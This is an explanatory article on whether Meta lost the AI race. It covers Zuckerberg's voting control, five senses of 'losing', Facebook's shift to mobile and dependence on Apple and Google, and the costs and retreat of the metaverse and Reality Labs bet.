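# Meta's move from the metaverse to AI, and whether it lost the AI race

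## What would it mean for Meta to lose the AI race?

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that began in 2004 as Facebook. It owns the social networks Facebook and Instagram and the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger, makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, and has released large AI models since 2023. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed so many people that observers began to dismiss Meta as a contender in the "AI race", the contest among a few companies to build the most capable AI systems. In October 2026 it released models that scored close to the best. Whether those observers were right depends partly on what they meant, because people use "losing the AI race" to mean at least five different things.

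### The company and the man who controls it

Meta estimates that about 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps on a given day, and calls them daily active people. Many people hold several accounts, so Meta uses machine-learning models to work out which accounts belong to the same person, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator. The models use signals such as device information and user names, and Meta calibrates them against surveys. It puts the margin of error at about 3%, which is more than 100 million people, and warns that the true error could be larger. It also estimated in late 2025 that bots, spam and other rule-breaking accounts made up less than 5% of the total. Even allowing generously for both, Meta reaches more than 3 billion people a day.

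Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $59.4 billion, or about 98%, came from advertising. Reality Labs, the division for headsets and glasses, brought in $0.4 billion and lost $4.6 billion. Advertising revenue rose 27% from a year earlier because Meta showed 14% more ads at an average price 12% higher. Meta can therefore profit from AI without selling it, by using it to choose posts that keep people scrolling past more ads and to choose ads better, which makes each one worth more to the advertiser.

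Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company but has about 61% of the votes. Most of his holding is in Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one (Gioino, 2026, *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*). On the share counts of April 2026, all the Class A shares together had about 39% of the votes, so their owners would lose a ballot even if they were unanimous. In PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an appeal on the website of an investor network, supporters of one vote per share put the backing for it among outside shareholders at 84% in 2024, but Meta kept both share classes. At the 2026 annual meeting, shareholders rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026).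 Zuckerberg's votes alone could decide that result.

In October 2026 Zuckerberg's holding companies, which hold 56.1% of the votes, approved a new corporate charter by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. The other shareholders learned of it from Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), which was issued for information only. The charter creates a class of nonvoting shares that Meta can use to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without diluting Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). That control was in no immediate danger. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority. A proposed California tax on billionaires' wealth was a more pressing worry. Meta feared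 that a large sale of shares to pay the tax could cut Zuckerberg's votes to about 53% or lower, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

Shareholders who dislike one of Zuckerberg's bets therefore can't stop it by voting, and can do little except sell their shares. Selling puts some pressure on Meta because it pays its staff partly in stock, $7.7 billion worth in the second quarter of 2026. A falling share price makes that pay less attractive to the researchers it wants to hire.

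### Some vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model predicts well. Further training on good answers and on tasks with checkable results enables it to answer questions, write and program.

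The finished weights are a file, which most leading developers keep private. They let people use the model through an app or a paid connection. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model. The developer can then no longer charge for each use or take back the copies people have downloaded. Llama, Meta's model family from 2023 to 2025, had open weights.

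An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one, and continues until it judges the task done. Because errors accumulate over these steps, a difference in quality that hardly shows in a short conversation can determine whether an agent is useful. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its mistakes will finish a hundred-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%.

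A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks let people compare models, but test questions can leak into the training text, developers can choose settings that raise their own model's score, and a test no longer distinguishes good models once they all score near the top.

A frontier model is a model at or near the best general capability available at the time. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because others have improved. No institution decides which models qualify. When Meta (2026) announced its third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called the newly launched Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", and readers had to judge for themselves whether it was close enough to the best models to count.

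### Three bets

Meta has staked itself on a new technology three times. From 2012 it rebuilt its business around mobile phones. In 2021 it took the name Meta and committed itself to the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. From 2023 it released the Llama language models, and in June 2025, after the disappointment of Llama 4, it put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. That division builds the Muse models. (Muse is also the name of Meta's AI assistant.)

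### Five ways to lose

In the plainest sense, losing would mean that Meta's models are worse than its rivals'. Benchmark scores are the obvious evidence, provided that someone other than the developer runs the tests and uses the same version for every model. The scores are more useful when converted into a lag, the number of months between a rival first reaching a given score and Meta reaching it. Tracking this lag over time shows whether Meta is catching up or falling further behind, which a table of today's scores cannot show. A single poor release is weak evidence, since one training run can go wrong for reasons that will not recur. Several in a row would suggest a problem with the organization.

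Meta could also build a good model that few people choose to use. The relevant measures would be how many people open Meta's assistant on purpose, how many still use it weeks later, and whether they bring it questions they used to take to a competitor such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Meta's 3.6 billion daily active people are not evidence of this demand, because they come to message friends and watch videos. Total taps on an AI button at the top of a messaging app are also a poor measure, because some are accidental and the number depends mostly on where the button is.

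The financial payoff is harder to judge. At the 2026 annual meeting, Zuckerberg named four opportunities in AI, according to Barchart: improving the existing apps and their advertising, personal agents, agents for businesses, and AI hardware. Only the first belongs to a business that already earns Meta tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Sales would be enough to judge the other three, but not advertising, because revenue figures don't separate growth caused by AI from growth that would have happened anyway. Meta could measure the difference by showing ads chosen by the new system to one random group of users and ads chosen by the old system to another. Only Meta can run that experiment, and outsiders see only what it publishes. AI could also raise revenue every year without earning back Meta's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. *Meta’s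 revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta expects this spending to be $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

Systems that rank ads and posts need not be the kind of language models that power chatbots. If these systems bring in most of Meta's financial gains from AI, the company could do very well even if its chatbot comes last.

Open weights are a separate contest. To lead it, a company needs the most capable model that anyone can download, and developers who build on that model. Independent scores for downloadable models would show which is most capable. Download counts, the number of modified versions in circulation, and the models that university groups and start-ups pick as their starting point would show which one developers build on. This is also the only one of the five contests that a company can lose by choosing to withdraw. If Meta stopped publishing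 weights, it would lose its place at once, even if its private models were the best it had ever made. Whether that would be a defeat depends on how much the company had benefited from publishing.

Finally, Meta could lose by running short of computing power or of people who know how to use it. A shortage of either now suggests weaker models later. The useful evidence on computing power is the number of AI chips already running in data centers, which is often much smaller than the number in press releases. The useful evidence on people is who joins, who leaves and how long the expensive recruits stay. Spending gives a rough idea of computing power. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut cites, puts expected spending on technology infrastructure at $790 billion for 2026, and the middle of Meta's forecast would be about 18% of that. But rising chip prices increase spending without adding capacity,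 some of the capacity goes to running the apps, and spending doesn't show whether the researchers are working on the right problems.

### Why the verdicts can differ

These five contests affect one another only loosely. Suppose Meta's best model trails the leader by six months. A programmer choosing an agent for long tasks has a strong reason to go elsewhere, since small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Someone who asks for a restaurant during a WhatsApp conversation may never notice the gap, and an advertiser selling shoes has no reason to care about it. If all three were asked whether Meta is losing, their honest answers would conflict.

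The timescales differ too. A model's standing can change within weeks of a rival's release. Habits and advertising revenue change over quarters or years, and a data center takes years to plan, build and fill. So even if a verdict on Llama 4 in April 2025 was correct about Meta's models that month, it could be a poor guide to the company's computing power in 2027.

Whether Meta lost also depends on which competitors are counted, since fourth place would be last in a field of four but in the top half of a field of ten. Gerut names Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Microsoft as Meta's competitors in the race for the most advanced models. Other lists would add Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or the Chinese developers.

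The competitors in the AI race have not agreed on a finish line. Zuckerberg describes Meta's aim as "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but there is no accepted test for having built it. Without a finish line, a lead only shows who is ahead on a certain date. Companies that are behind also get a good deal of help, because developers publish some of their methods, researchers take what they know to new employers, and anyone can study a competitor's open weights. A company with Meta's advertising income, and a chief executive whom nobody can vote out, can pay for another attempt after a failure that would ruin a smaller firm. It is fairly easy to show that such a company is behind, but to show that it has lost for good, one would have to explain why its next attempt must fail too.

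Meta could lose in a few ways. It could run out of money, or Zuckerberg could lose interest. If the best models do a growing share of AI research, the leader could build its next model sooner than anyone else, and its lead would keep growing. A company six months behind at the wrong moment might then never catch up. Customers could also build so much on one or two suppliers' products that a better one arriving later would make little difference. Roughly that happened with phones, where Apple and Google ended up with the operating systems. In July 2026 Meta still listed its dependence on "mobile operating systems, networks, and standards that we do not control" among its business risks.

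## What did Facebook learn from the shift to mobile phones?

Facebook gave the same warning in February 2012, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) reported 845 million monthly users, more than 425 million of whom used Facebook on mobile devices. The company showed no ads on those devices and earned no meaningful revenue from mobile use, although advertising had brought in 85% of its revenue in 2011. Most mobile users also visited Facebook on a personal computer, where they did see ads. If they used their phones instead, Facebook would lose that advertising revenue.

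The company also said that it depended on Android and iOS, the phone operating systems of Google and Apple. A change to either could make Facebook work worse or favor a competing product. Google already had one, the social network Google+.

### Rebuilding the apps

Facebook was quick to put an app on phones. Its iPhone app came out in July 2008 and its Android app in September 2009, according to *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms* (Wallace, 2026). But the company was late to make a good app and to earn any income from it.

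Facebook had built its apps largely out of web pages written in HTML5, a version of the language that browsers read. The alternative was native code, which programmers write separately for each operating system. HTML5 was meant to let a single app work on many devices and screen sizes, but Search Engine Journal reported that Facebook had not allowed for the loss of speed and stability.

At a conference in September 2012, Zuckerberg said the company's biggest mistake was "betting too much on HTML5 as opposed to native." "We burnt two years," he added, according to Softpedia's *Zuckerberg is going native, HTML5 for mobile apps was a big mistake* (2012). By then engineers had rewritten the iPhone app in native code. Zuckerberg said people had been reading twice as many stories in their feeds since the update, according to iClarified's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Facebook's Biggest Mistake Was Focusing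 on HTML5* (2012). This is the company's own figure, but it is a large effect for a change that mostly made the app faster.

The headlines left out part of Zuckerberg's remark. Langel (2012), a Facebook employee, posted a transcript in which Zuckerberg also said that more people used Facebook each day through a phone's browser than through the iPhone and Android apps combined. The Register's *HTML5 isn't Facebook's 'biggest mistake'* (2012) called HTML5 an excuse from a chief executive whose company had lost half its market value. The objection has some force, because a faster app would not have rescued Facebook's finances if it still carried no ads.

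### Ads that fit a phone

On a computer, Facebook could place ads in a column beside the posts. A phone screen has no room for that column, so Facebook put ads into the News Feed, the scrolling list of posts, where an ad takes the place of a post. It began selling mobile ads in early 2012. Zuckerberg also made the product teams work on earning money from their products, according to Facebook's third-quarter 2012 results.

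Facebook showed fewer ads on phones than on computers, but ads in the feed were more prominent, people responded to them more, and advertisers paid more for each. In 2014 the number of ads fell by 40% while the average price rose by 173%. Together, these changes roughly match the 65% growth in advertising revenue that Facebook reported (0.60 × 2.73 ≈ 1.64). Phones were only part of the cause, since Facebook also cut the number of ads outside the feed that year and made each one more prominent.

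The shares in the table below come from Facebook's annual reports for 2013 and 2015, its results for 2017 and its *Q4 2018 Earnings Release* (2019).

| Year | Advertising revenue | Mobile share in the fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $4.3 billion | 23% |
| 2013 | $7.0 billion | 53% |
| 2014 | $11.5 billion | 69% |
| 2015 | $17.1 billion | 80% |
| 2016 | $26.9 billion | 84% |
| 2017 | $39.9 billion | 89% |
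| 2018 | $55.0 billion | 93% |

Mobile's share of Facebook's annual advertising revenue rose from 11% in 2012 to 45% in 2013, 65% in 2014 and 77% in 2015. Those percentages imply that mobile ad revenue grew from about $0.5 billion to about $13 billion in three years. Revenue from ads on computers stayed between $3.8 billion and $4.0 billion, so phones supplied almost all the growth. Mobile's share reached 93% in the first quarter of 2019, and Facebook had stopped reporting it by the end of that year.

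Griffith (2014), in *Facebook triumphant with mobile, less so with teens*, declared Facebook "officially a mobile company" after mobile ads passed half of its ad revenue, less than two years after the first one ran. Facebook sold its shares at $38 in May 2012, and the price fell as low as $17.55 before reaching $58.58 by the end of 2013.

### What Instagram and WhatsApp added

Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014, both of which had started on phones. Facebook (2020) estimated that 2.26 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in December 2019, while Facebook itself had 1.66 billion daily users. The company counts the two figures differently, so the gap of 600 million is only a rough measure of how many people the other apps added.

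Instagram's main financial contribution was more places to show ads. In late 2018, the number of ads people saw across the company's apps rose by 34%. The finance chief, David Wehner, attributed the rise mainly to Instagram, along with the mobile News Feed, according to MarTech's *Facebook ad revenue tops $16.6 billion, driven by Instagram, Stories*. Few of the people who saw those ads were new to the company. Facebook (2020) stated in its annual report that people who used neither Facebook nor Messenger brought in no material share of revenue. But if a competitor had owned Instagram, it would have earned money from the time Facebook's users spent there.

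WhatsApp brought Facebook more users but very little advertising. The same annual report listed Facebook, Instagram and Messenger as places where the company showed ads, but not WhatsApp. Buying Instagram and WhatsApp didn't make the company less dependent on Apple and Google, because both apps ran on the same phones as Facebook's own app.

### The Facebook phone

In 2013 Facebook tried to reach users more directly than an app allows with Facebook Home, software that replaced the home and lock screens of an Android phone with posts and photos from the feed. The manufacturer HTC sold a phone with Home already installed, the HTC First, for $99 with a contract. About a month later the carrier AT&T cut the price to $0.99, according to *Could Meta Take On the iPhone?* (Ehsan, 2026).

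A cut that deep so soon suggests that few people wanted the phone, although it doesn't show whether they disliked the software, the handset or the idea. Ehsan points out that Facebook controlled only the top layer of software. HTC made the hardware, Google made the operating system and AT&T sold the phone. The same year, Facebook sent updates to its Android app without going through Google's app store, and Google banned the practice.

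### How platform dependence works

Platform dependence means relying on another company's operating system or app store, whose owner can change the rules. The owner of the operating system controls which data and functions an app can use, and the owner of the app store controls which apps and updates reach the phone. A developer that objects to a new rule can threaten to leave, but its users probably won't follow, because their contacts, photos and payment cards are on the phone. The developer usually complies and finds out afterwards how much the rule hurts its business.

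Apple's App Tracking Transparency is the best-known case. Before it, iOS gave each iPhone an advertising number, which apps could read unless the owner had turned this off in the settings. If someone saw an ad for shoes on Facebook and later bought a pair in the shop's own app, that app could report the purchase to Facebook along with the phone's advertising number. Facebook could match the purchase to the ad, tell the shop that the ad had worked, and learn a little about who buys shoes.

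Starting with iOS 14.5 in April 2021, Apple required apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refused, iOS withheld the phone's advertising identifier, so Facebook could not use it to match the user's activity across apps. Facebook could still see what people did inside its own apps. The "vast majority" of iPhone users refused, according to PhoneArena's *Meta shares collapse, drop over $79 after report paints a bleak picture*.

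MacTrast quotes Sheryl Sandberg, then Meta's chief operating officer, describing two kinds of harm to advertisers. Ads reached the right people less often, so each sale cost more, and sales became harder to measure. Poor measurement can cost Meta money even when the ads work as well as before. If a shop spends $1,000 on ads that produce 50 sales, each sale costs it $20. If Facebook can trace only 25 of those sales, the cost appears to be $40, and the shop may move its budget elsewhere. With fewer purchases to learn from, Facebook also targets ads less accurately, which raises the true cost of each sale.

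In February 2022 Wehner estimated that the change would reduce Meta's revenue that year by "on the order of $10 billion". That was about 9% of Meta's 2021 advertising revenue, which was about $115 billion (Fortune, 2022). The shares fell by 25% the next day, partly because Meta had also given a weak forecast. According to ITPro's *Meta says Apple's iOS privacy changes will cost it $10 billion*, Wehner blamed supply problems and inflation as well as Apple's rule.

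The $10 billion figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is the difference between a forecast and a hypothetical 2022 in which Apple had changed nothing, which outsiders can't check. Meta had a reason to overstate the damage, because it was in a public dispute with Apple, but also a reason to understate it, because its shareholders were nervous.

### The argument in 2026

Zuckerberg has drawn on this experience to defend his plans for AI. In a 2024 post that Wallace quotes, he wrote that building services "constrained by what Apple will let us build" was one of his formative experiences, and argued for giving AI models away so that no single company could control access to them. By October 2026 he was describing Meta as a "full-stack tech company" that builds its own data centers, chips, basic infrastructure and models.

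Wallace suggests that years of friction with Apple and Google may explain this push. Zuckerberg gave a milder explanation, saying that owning the stack was less about having a platform for its own sake than about "being able to build the best things".

Meta is extending this ambition to devices. On December 1, 2026, it began selling the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device for using its Muse assistant that can't make phone calls. Meta has not announced a phone. Two days after the Charm went on sale, an interviewer asked Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, about a larger handheld device with a screen, and he said, "I'd consider it," according to Ehsan.

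### Was dependence so bad?

Facebook did extremely well on other companies' phones, and its revenue rose from $5.1 billion in 2012 to $70.7 billion in 2019. Apple and Google paid to develop the operating systems and persuaded billions of people to carry the devices, and Facebook benefited from both without having to make a successful phone. Even the 2021 change did no lasting damage visible from outside the company. Meta earned more than half as much from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 as in all of 2021.

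That record understates the cost because it leaves out businesses that Facebook lost or never had. On computers, Facebook was itself a platform. It required developers of games on its website to use its payment system, and took a fee. Payments and other fees fell from 15% of its revenue in 2011 to 5% in 2015, and Facebook blamed the decline in payments on the move to phones. No one knows what it might have earned from a successful phone of its own, but the HTC First gives little reason to think it could have built one.

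Apple made apps ask users for permission to track them, and most users said no, so some of Facebook's lost revenue also came from users' own wishes. A Facebook phone would have protected that revenue only by not asking, or by asking in a way that led more users to agree.

Ehsan reports that Meta expects Reality Labs, which traces back to the 2014 purchase of the headset maker Oculus, to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. At Meta's current size, another 9% loss of advertising revenue would come to about $20 billion a year. So Meta is spending about as much to become independent of Apple and Google as it would lose if either repeated Apple's 2021 privacy change. The spending could still be worthwhile if the devices eventually make money, or if the next rule is much worse. But it has not yet made Meta independent, since the Muse assistant also runs as an iPhone app.

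The lesson from phones applies better to devices than to data centers and AI models. Only a device that can replace the phone would free Meta from Apple's and Google's rules. Owning data centers and models protects Meta from other suppliers, but those suppliers have less control over their customers. Two companies control nearly all phone operating systems, and people rarely switch between them. Several companies sell access to good AI models, and a developer that dislikes one supplier's terms can often move to another. The case for owning models would be much closer to the case for owning phones if the best model came from a single company that refused to sell to Meta, or if changing suppliers became very hard.

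Devices may matter more for AI than they did for social networking. An agent that books, buys and sends messages on someone's behalf needs access to other apps, and the maker of the operating system decides how much access it gets. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, calls the iPhone "the intelligent personal hub", which is the role Meta wants for Muse. Apple therefore has more reason to obstruct Meta's assistant than it had to obstruct Meta's feed, because social networking was never an important business for Apple.

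The shift to mobile showed that Facebook could start late and recover quickly. But in 2012 half of its users were already opening Facebook on their phones. The company had to give them a better app and find a place for the ads, whereas Meta must first persuade people to use its AI assistant.

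## Why did Meta bet on the metaverse, and what came of it?

In March 2014 Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, a start-up that had not yet sold a virtual-reality headset to consumers. Such a headset puts a screen in front of each eye and tracks the wearer's head, so the picture changes as a real scene would when the wearer looks around. Augmented-reality glasses are transparent and add computer images to the wearer's surroundings. They are much harder to build because the display, battery and processor must fit into something light enough to wear all day.

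Zuckerberg explained the plan to senior colleagues in a June 2015 email, which became public through *The History of the Future* (2019), Blake Harris's history of Oculus. He argued that Facebook was vulnerable on phones because Google and Apple made the major platforms. He expected virtual and augmented reality to be the next major platform in about ten years, and said Facebook needed to own both that platform and its main apps.

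A company with that goal has to spend heavily for years on products that few people want yet, because if it waits for customers to appear, another company may own the platform by then. So early losses alone didn't show that the bet was failing.

### The new name

On October 28, 2021, Facebook changed its name to Meta. In a letter that day, Zuckerberg described the metaverse as "an embodied internet" that people would be inside instead of viewing on a screen. They would meet as avatars, work, play, and buy virtual goods they could take from one company's world to another's. Headsets would give the fullest experience, but people could also use augmented-reality glasses, phones and computers. Zuckerberg hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade.

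People soon used "metaverse" more narrowly, to mean virtual worlds visited in a headset, especially Meta's own Horizon Worlds. This affects how to judge the bet, because Zuckerberg's definition included glasses and the meaning most critics came to use did not.

The announcement came a few weeks after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on the harm Facebook and Instagram did to some users. Many critics thought the new name was meant to distract from the scandal. The strategy was already in the 2015 email, six years before the scandal, but that doesn't explain why Zuckerberg renamed the company that month.

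### What it cost

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, began reporting Reality Labs separately with its results for the last quarter of 2021. The table below combines those results with later ones from Meta (2024) and Meta (2026). The last column compares Reality Labs' loss each year with the operating profit of Meta's apps, which paid for it.

| Year | Reality Labs revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of the apps' operating profit |
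|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion | 17% |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | 18% |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion | 32% |
| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion | 19% |

Over these six years Reality Labs lost $83.6 billion. It also took in $11.8 billion, so its total spending was about $95 billion.

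Reality Labs' revenue doubled in 2020 and again in 2021, which looked like the start of a new market. It then stopped growing, and in 2025 it was still slightly below its 2021 level. Between 2021 and 2025, the division's yearly costs rose from $12.5 billion to $21.4 billion, which raised its spending per dollar of revenue from about $5.50 to about $9.70.

The division lost $4.0 billion, $4.6 billion and $4.1 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, on revenue of $402 million, $431 million and $443 million. Meta expects it to lose $18 billion to $19 billion for the full year and about $15 billion in 2027, and Zuckerberg told investors that it should move toward profitability after that, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The 2026 forecast implies a fourth-quarter loss of $5 billion to $6 billion, similar to a year earlier.

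Published totals for the losses differ because they start from different dates. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the total at nearly $88 billion by the middle of 2026, which matches the losses since the last quarter of 2020. The total since the start of 2019, the earliest year for which Meta has given figures, passed $100 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals exclude the price of Oculus.

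### Quest and Horizon Worlds

The early growth came from the Quest 2, a $299 headset released in October 2020 that worked without a computer. Meta's finance chief attributed the division's revenue in late 2021 to strong holiday sales of the Quest 2, UploadVR reported. By early 2023 Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets across all models, according to an internal presentation described by The Verge. That made Quest the most successful line of virtual-reality headsets so far. But the presentation included a warning that newer buyers were using their headsets less than early enthusiasts had.

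In October 2022, Meta released the Quest Pro, a more expensive device aimed partly at office work, for $1,500. Less than five months later, it cut the price to $1,000. The cheaper Quest 3 and Quest 3S followed in 2023 and 2024, but neither lifted the division's yearly revenue above its 2021 level.

Horizon Worlds was supposed to give people a reason to put the headset on. Its users appear as cartoonish avatars, visit places that Meta or other users have built, and talk or play games there. Meta opened it to adults in the United States and Canada in December 2021. The company aimed for 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022, then lowered the target to 280,000, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in October 2022. The actual number was below 200,000. Most visitors didn't come back after the first month, and only about 9% of user-built worlds ever received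 at least 50 visitors.

In a memo that The Verge published the same month, Vishal Shah, who ran Meta's metaverse work, complained that even Meta's own employees were spending little time in Horizon Worlds and that it had too many bugs.

Meta's apps reached 2.8 billion people a day when Horizon Worlds opened. In late 2022, Horizon Worlds had fewer than one monthly user for every 14,000 of those people. Meta could advertise it to all its users, but they and their friends each needed a headset costing hundreds of dollars to enter. In 2023, Meta released a version for phones and web browsers. People no longer had to buy a headset, but without one they lost the sense of being inside another place, which was meant to set the metaverse apart.

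### How much went into glasses

Meta doesn't publish separate figures for headsets, virtual worlds and glasses. The best available evidence is a December 2022 post in which Andrew Bosworth, who ran Reality Labs, wrote that about half of the division's operating expenses went to augmented reality. The division spent $15.9 billion that year, so roughly $8 billion would have gone to glasses and related research, and a similar amount to everything else.

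If the same split held from 2020 to 2025, glasses and virtual reality each cost nearly $50 billion. The split probably didn't stay exactly the same, though. In January 2026 Zuckerberg said most of the division's investment would go to glasses and other wearables from then on, which suggests the share for glasses was rising.

The claim that Meta wasted $80 billion on virtual worlds is probably too high by tens of billions. The figure is right for the metaverse as Zuckerberg used the word in 2021, which included the glasses. It is inconsistent to count the glasses as part of the metaverse when praising the vision but leave them out when adding up the losses.

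The research on glasses produced Orion, a prototype that Meta showed in September 2024. It projected images across a wide part of the wearer's view and came with a wristband that detected electrical signals in the muscles, so the wearer could control it with small finger movements. The Verge put the cost at around $10,000 a pair, and Meta decided not to sell it. A year later Meta began selling a simpler product, the $799 Ray-Ban Display, which comes with the wristband and has a small screen in one lens.

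### The retreat

Investors turned against the bet soon after they saw its cost. Meta's shares fell in February 2022 after the company first reported Reality Labs' results separately, though its warning about Apple's privacy rule also contributed to the fall. SlashGear described the division as an anchor on an otherwise good year. The shares kept falling and lost about 64% of their value in 2022.

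The metaverse explains only part of the fall, though many people blamed it for all of it. Meta's operating profit dropped from $46.8 billion in 2021 to $28.9 billion in 2022, a decline of $17.8 billion. The apps accounted for $14.3 billion of that, and the growing loss at Reality Labs accounted for the other $3.5 billion. The apps faced Apple's new rule, more competition for people's time, and a shift toward short videos that earned less from ads than the feed did. Meta also recorded $4.6 billion of restructuring charges in 2022, but even if all of them fell on the apps, the rest of the apps' decline would be almost three times the increase in the Reality Labs loss.

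Reality Labs also did not account for the rise in data center spending. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the division did not need much computing capacity, and that the planned increase in capital expenditure was for AI and machine learning. Reality Labs could compete with the company's AI work for money and engineers, but not much for servers.

In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter asking Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capital expenditure by at least $5 billion a year, and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. Meta's theme for 2023 was the "Year of Efficiency". By the end of that year it had 22% fewer employees than a year before, and capital expenditure had fallen by about $4 billion.

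Meta therefore met Gerstner's first request and most of his second, but not his third. Reality Labs spent $18 billion in 2023, more than in any previous year. On an earnings call that February, Zuckerberg said investing in the metaverse remained a top priority and "our priorities haven't changed since last year" (Fortune, 2023). Meta expected the division's losses to "increase meaningfully" in 2024, and they did. Meta's shares still nearly tripled in 2023, which is further evidence that investors had worried more about the advertising business than about headsets.

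Meta did not really retreat from virtual reality until 2026. In January it laid off about 1,500 people, roughly a tenth of Reality Labs, and closed Armature, Sanzaru and Twisted Pixel, three studios that made games for Quest. The loss of the studios was noticeable by September. At its annual conference, Connect, Meta announced no new Quest and none of the big-budget exclusive games it used to pay for, according to *Meta Connect 2026* (2026), a guide to the event.

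Meta was less decisive about Horizon Worlds. In March 2026 it announced that it would remove the app from Quest headsets in June and continue it on phones. Within days, after users complained, Bosworth said that existing worlds would keep working in virtual reality. New development would still go to the phone version, although Meta had originally planned for people to enter Horizon Worlds mainly through the headset.

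In October Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would develop virtual reality more slowly to put its AI plans first, and would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs", according to Output Lag. Reality Labs revenue had just fallen 6% from a year earlier because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets. Reality Labs' expected loss of $15 billion in 2027 would still be larger than its loss in 2022, the year of Gerstner's letter, but Meta can bear it more easily now because its apps' profits have more than doubled since then.

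### Glasses that people bought

While headset sales stalled, Meta's smart glasses, a much simpler device, began to sell. Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban. Their first product, the Ray-Ban Stories of 2021, had cameras and speakers but no display, and did badly. The Wall Street Journal reported that by early 2023 the companies had sold about 300,000 pairs, and that fewer than a tenth of owners used them in a given month.

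The second version, Ray-Ban Meta, came out in October 2023 at $299, with a better camera and better sound. Meta later added an AI assistant that could answer questions about what the wearer was looking at. EssilorLuxottica reported sales of about 2 million pairs by early 2025, and more than 7 million pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025 alone. Meta's *Save the Date*, an invitation to the 2026 conference, called AI glasses one of the fastest-growing categories in the history of consumer electronics. Meta gave no comparison to support that, but sales did grow fast from 2024 to 2025.

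These sales are hard to see in Meta's accounts. At $299 each, 7 million pairs would bring in about $2.1 billion in shops, nearly as much as Reality Labs' total revenue for 2025. That total also includes Quest headsets and software, so EssilorLuxottica and the shops must keep a large part of what customers pay for the glasses. The flat revenue in the table therefore doesn't reflect the change in what people were buying, and popular glasses don't necessarily earn Meta much money.

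At Connect in September 2026, Meta showed several new devices:

| Device | US price | Main features | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | From $449 | Camera, six microphones, an hour more battery life than before | September 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | From $349 | No camera, 43 grams, up to 12 hours per charge | October 2026 |
| Muse Charm | $299 | Handheld device for Meta's AI assistant | December 2026 |
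| Meta VR Glasses | $1,299.99 | Virtual reality in a light frame | Spring 2027 |

The Muse Charm is about the size of an Apple Watch, according to Ubergizmo's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026). Meta also sells glasses under its own name from $299, so buyers no longer have to choose Ray-Bans.

The VR Glasses are the clearest product of years of headset research. They weigh about 100 grams because Meta moved the processor, battery and storage into a separate unit that clips to a pocket (Horaczek, 2026, *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*). That unit weighs roughly another 300 grams and connects by a cable. Weight on the face had long been one of the main complaints about headsets, and this design removes most of that weight. But the glasses cost more than four times as much as the Quest 2 did at launch, and the price doesn't include controllers.

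Meta advertises them first as a personal cinema, then for watching sports, working and playing games. Visiting virtual worlds is not among the main uses. The 2021 idea survives mostly in "hologram calling", which shows the other person as a lifelike 3D figure and works with apps such as WhatsApp and Zoom.

### A failed bet, or early work on AI hardware?

Morningstar's *Meta Earnings*, an investment analysis, described Reality Labs as a "scarring" misallocation of capital that had made investors doubt Meta's AI spending as well. There is a strong case for that judgment. Horizon Worlds missed even its reduced target by a wide margin, headset revenue stalled after 2021, and Meta cut back its own studios. Zuckerberg hoped for a billion users by 2031, but Horizon Worlds has only a few hundred thousand and Meta is moving resources elsewhere, so it has almost no chance of reaching that number.

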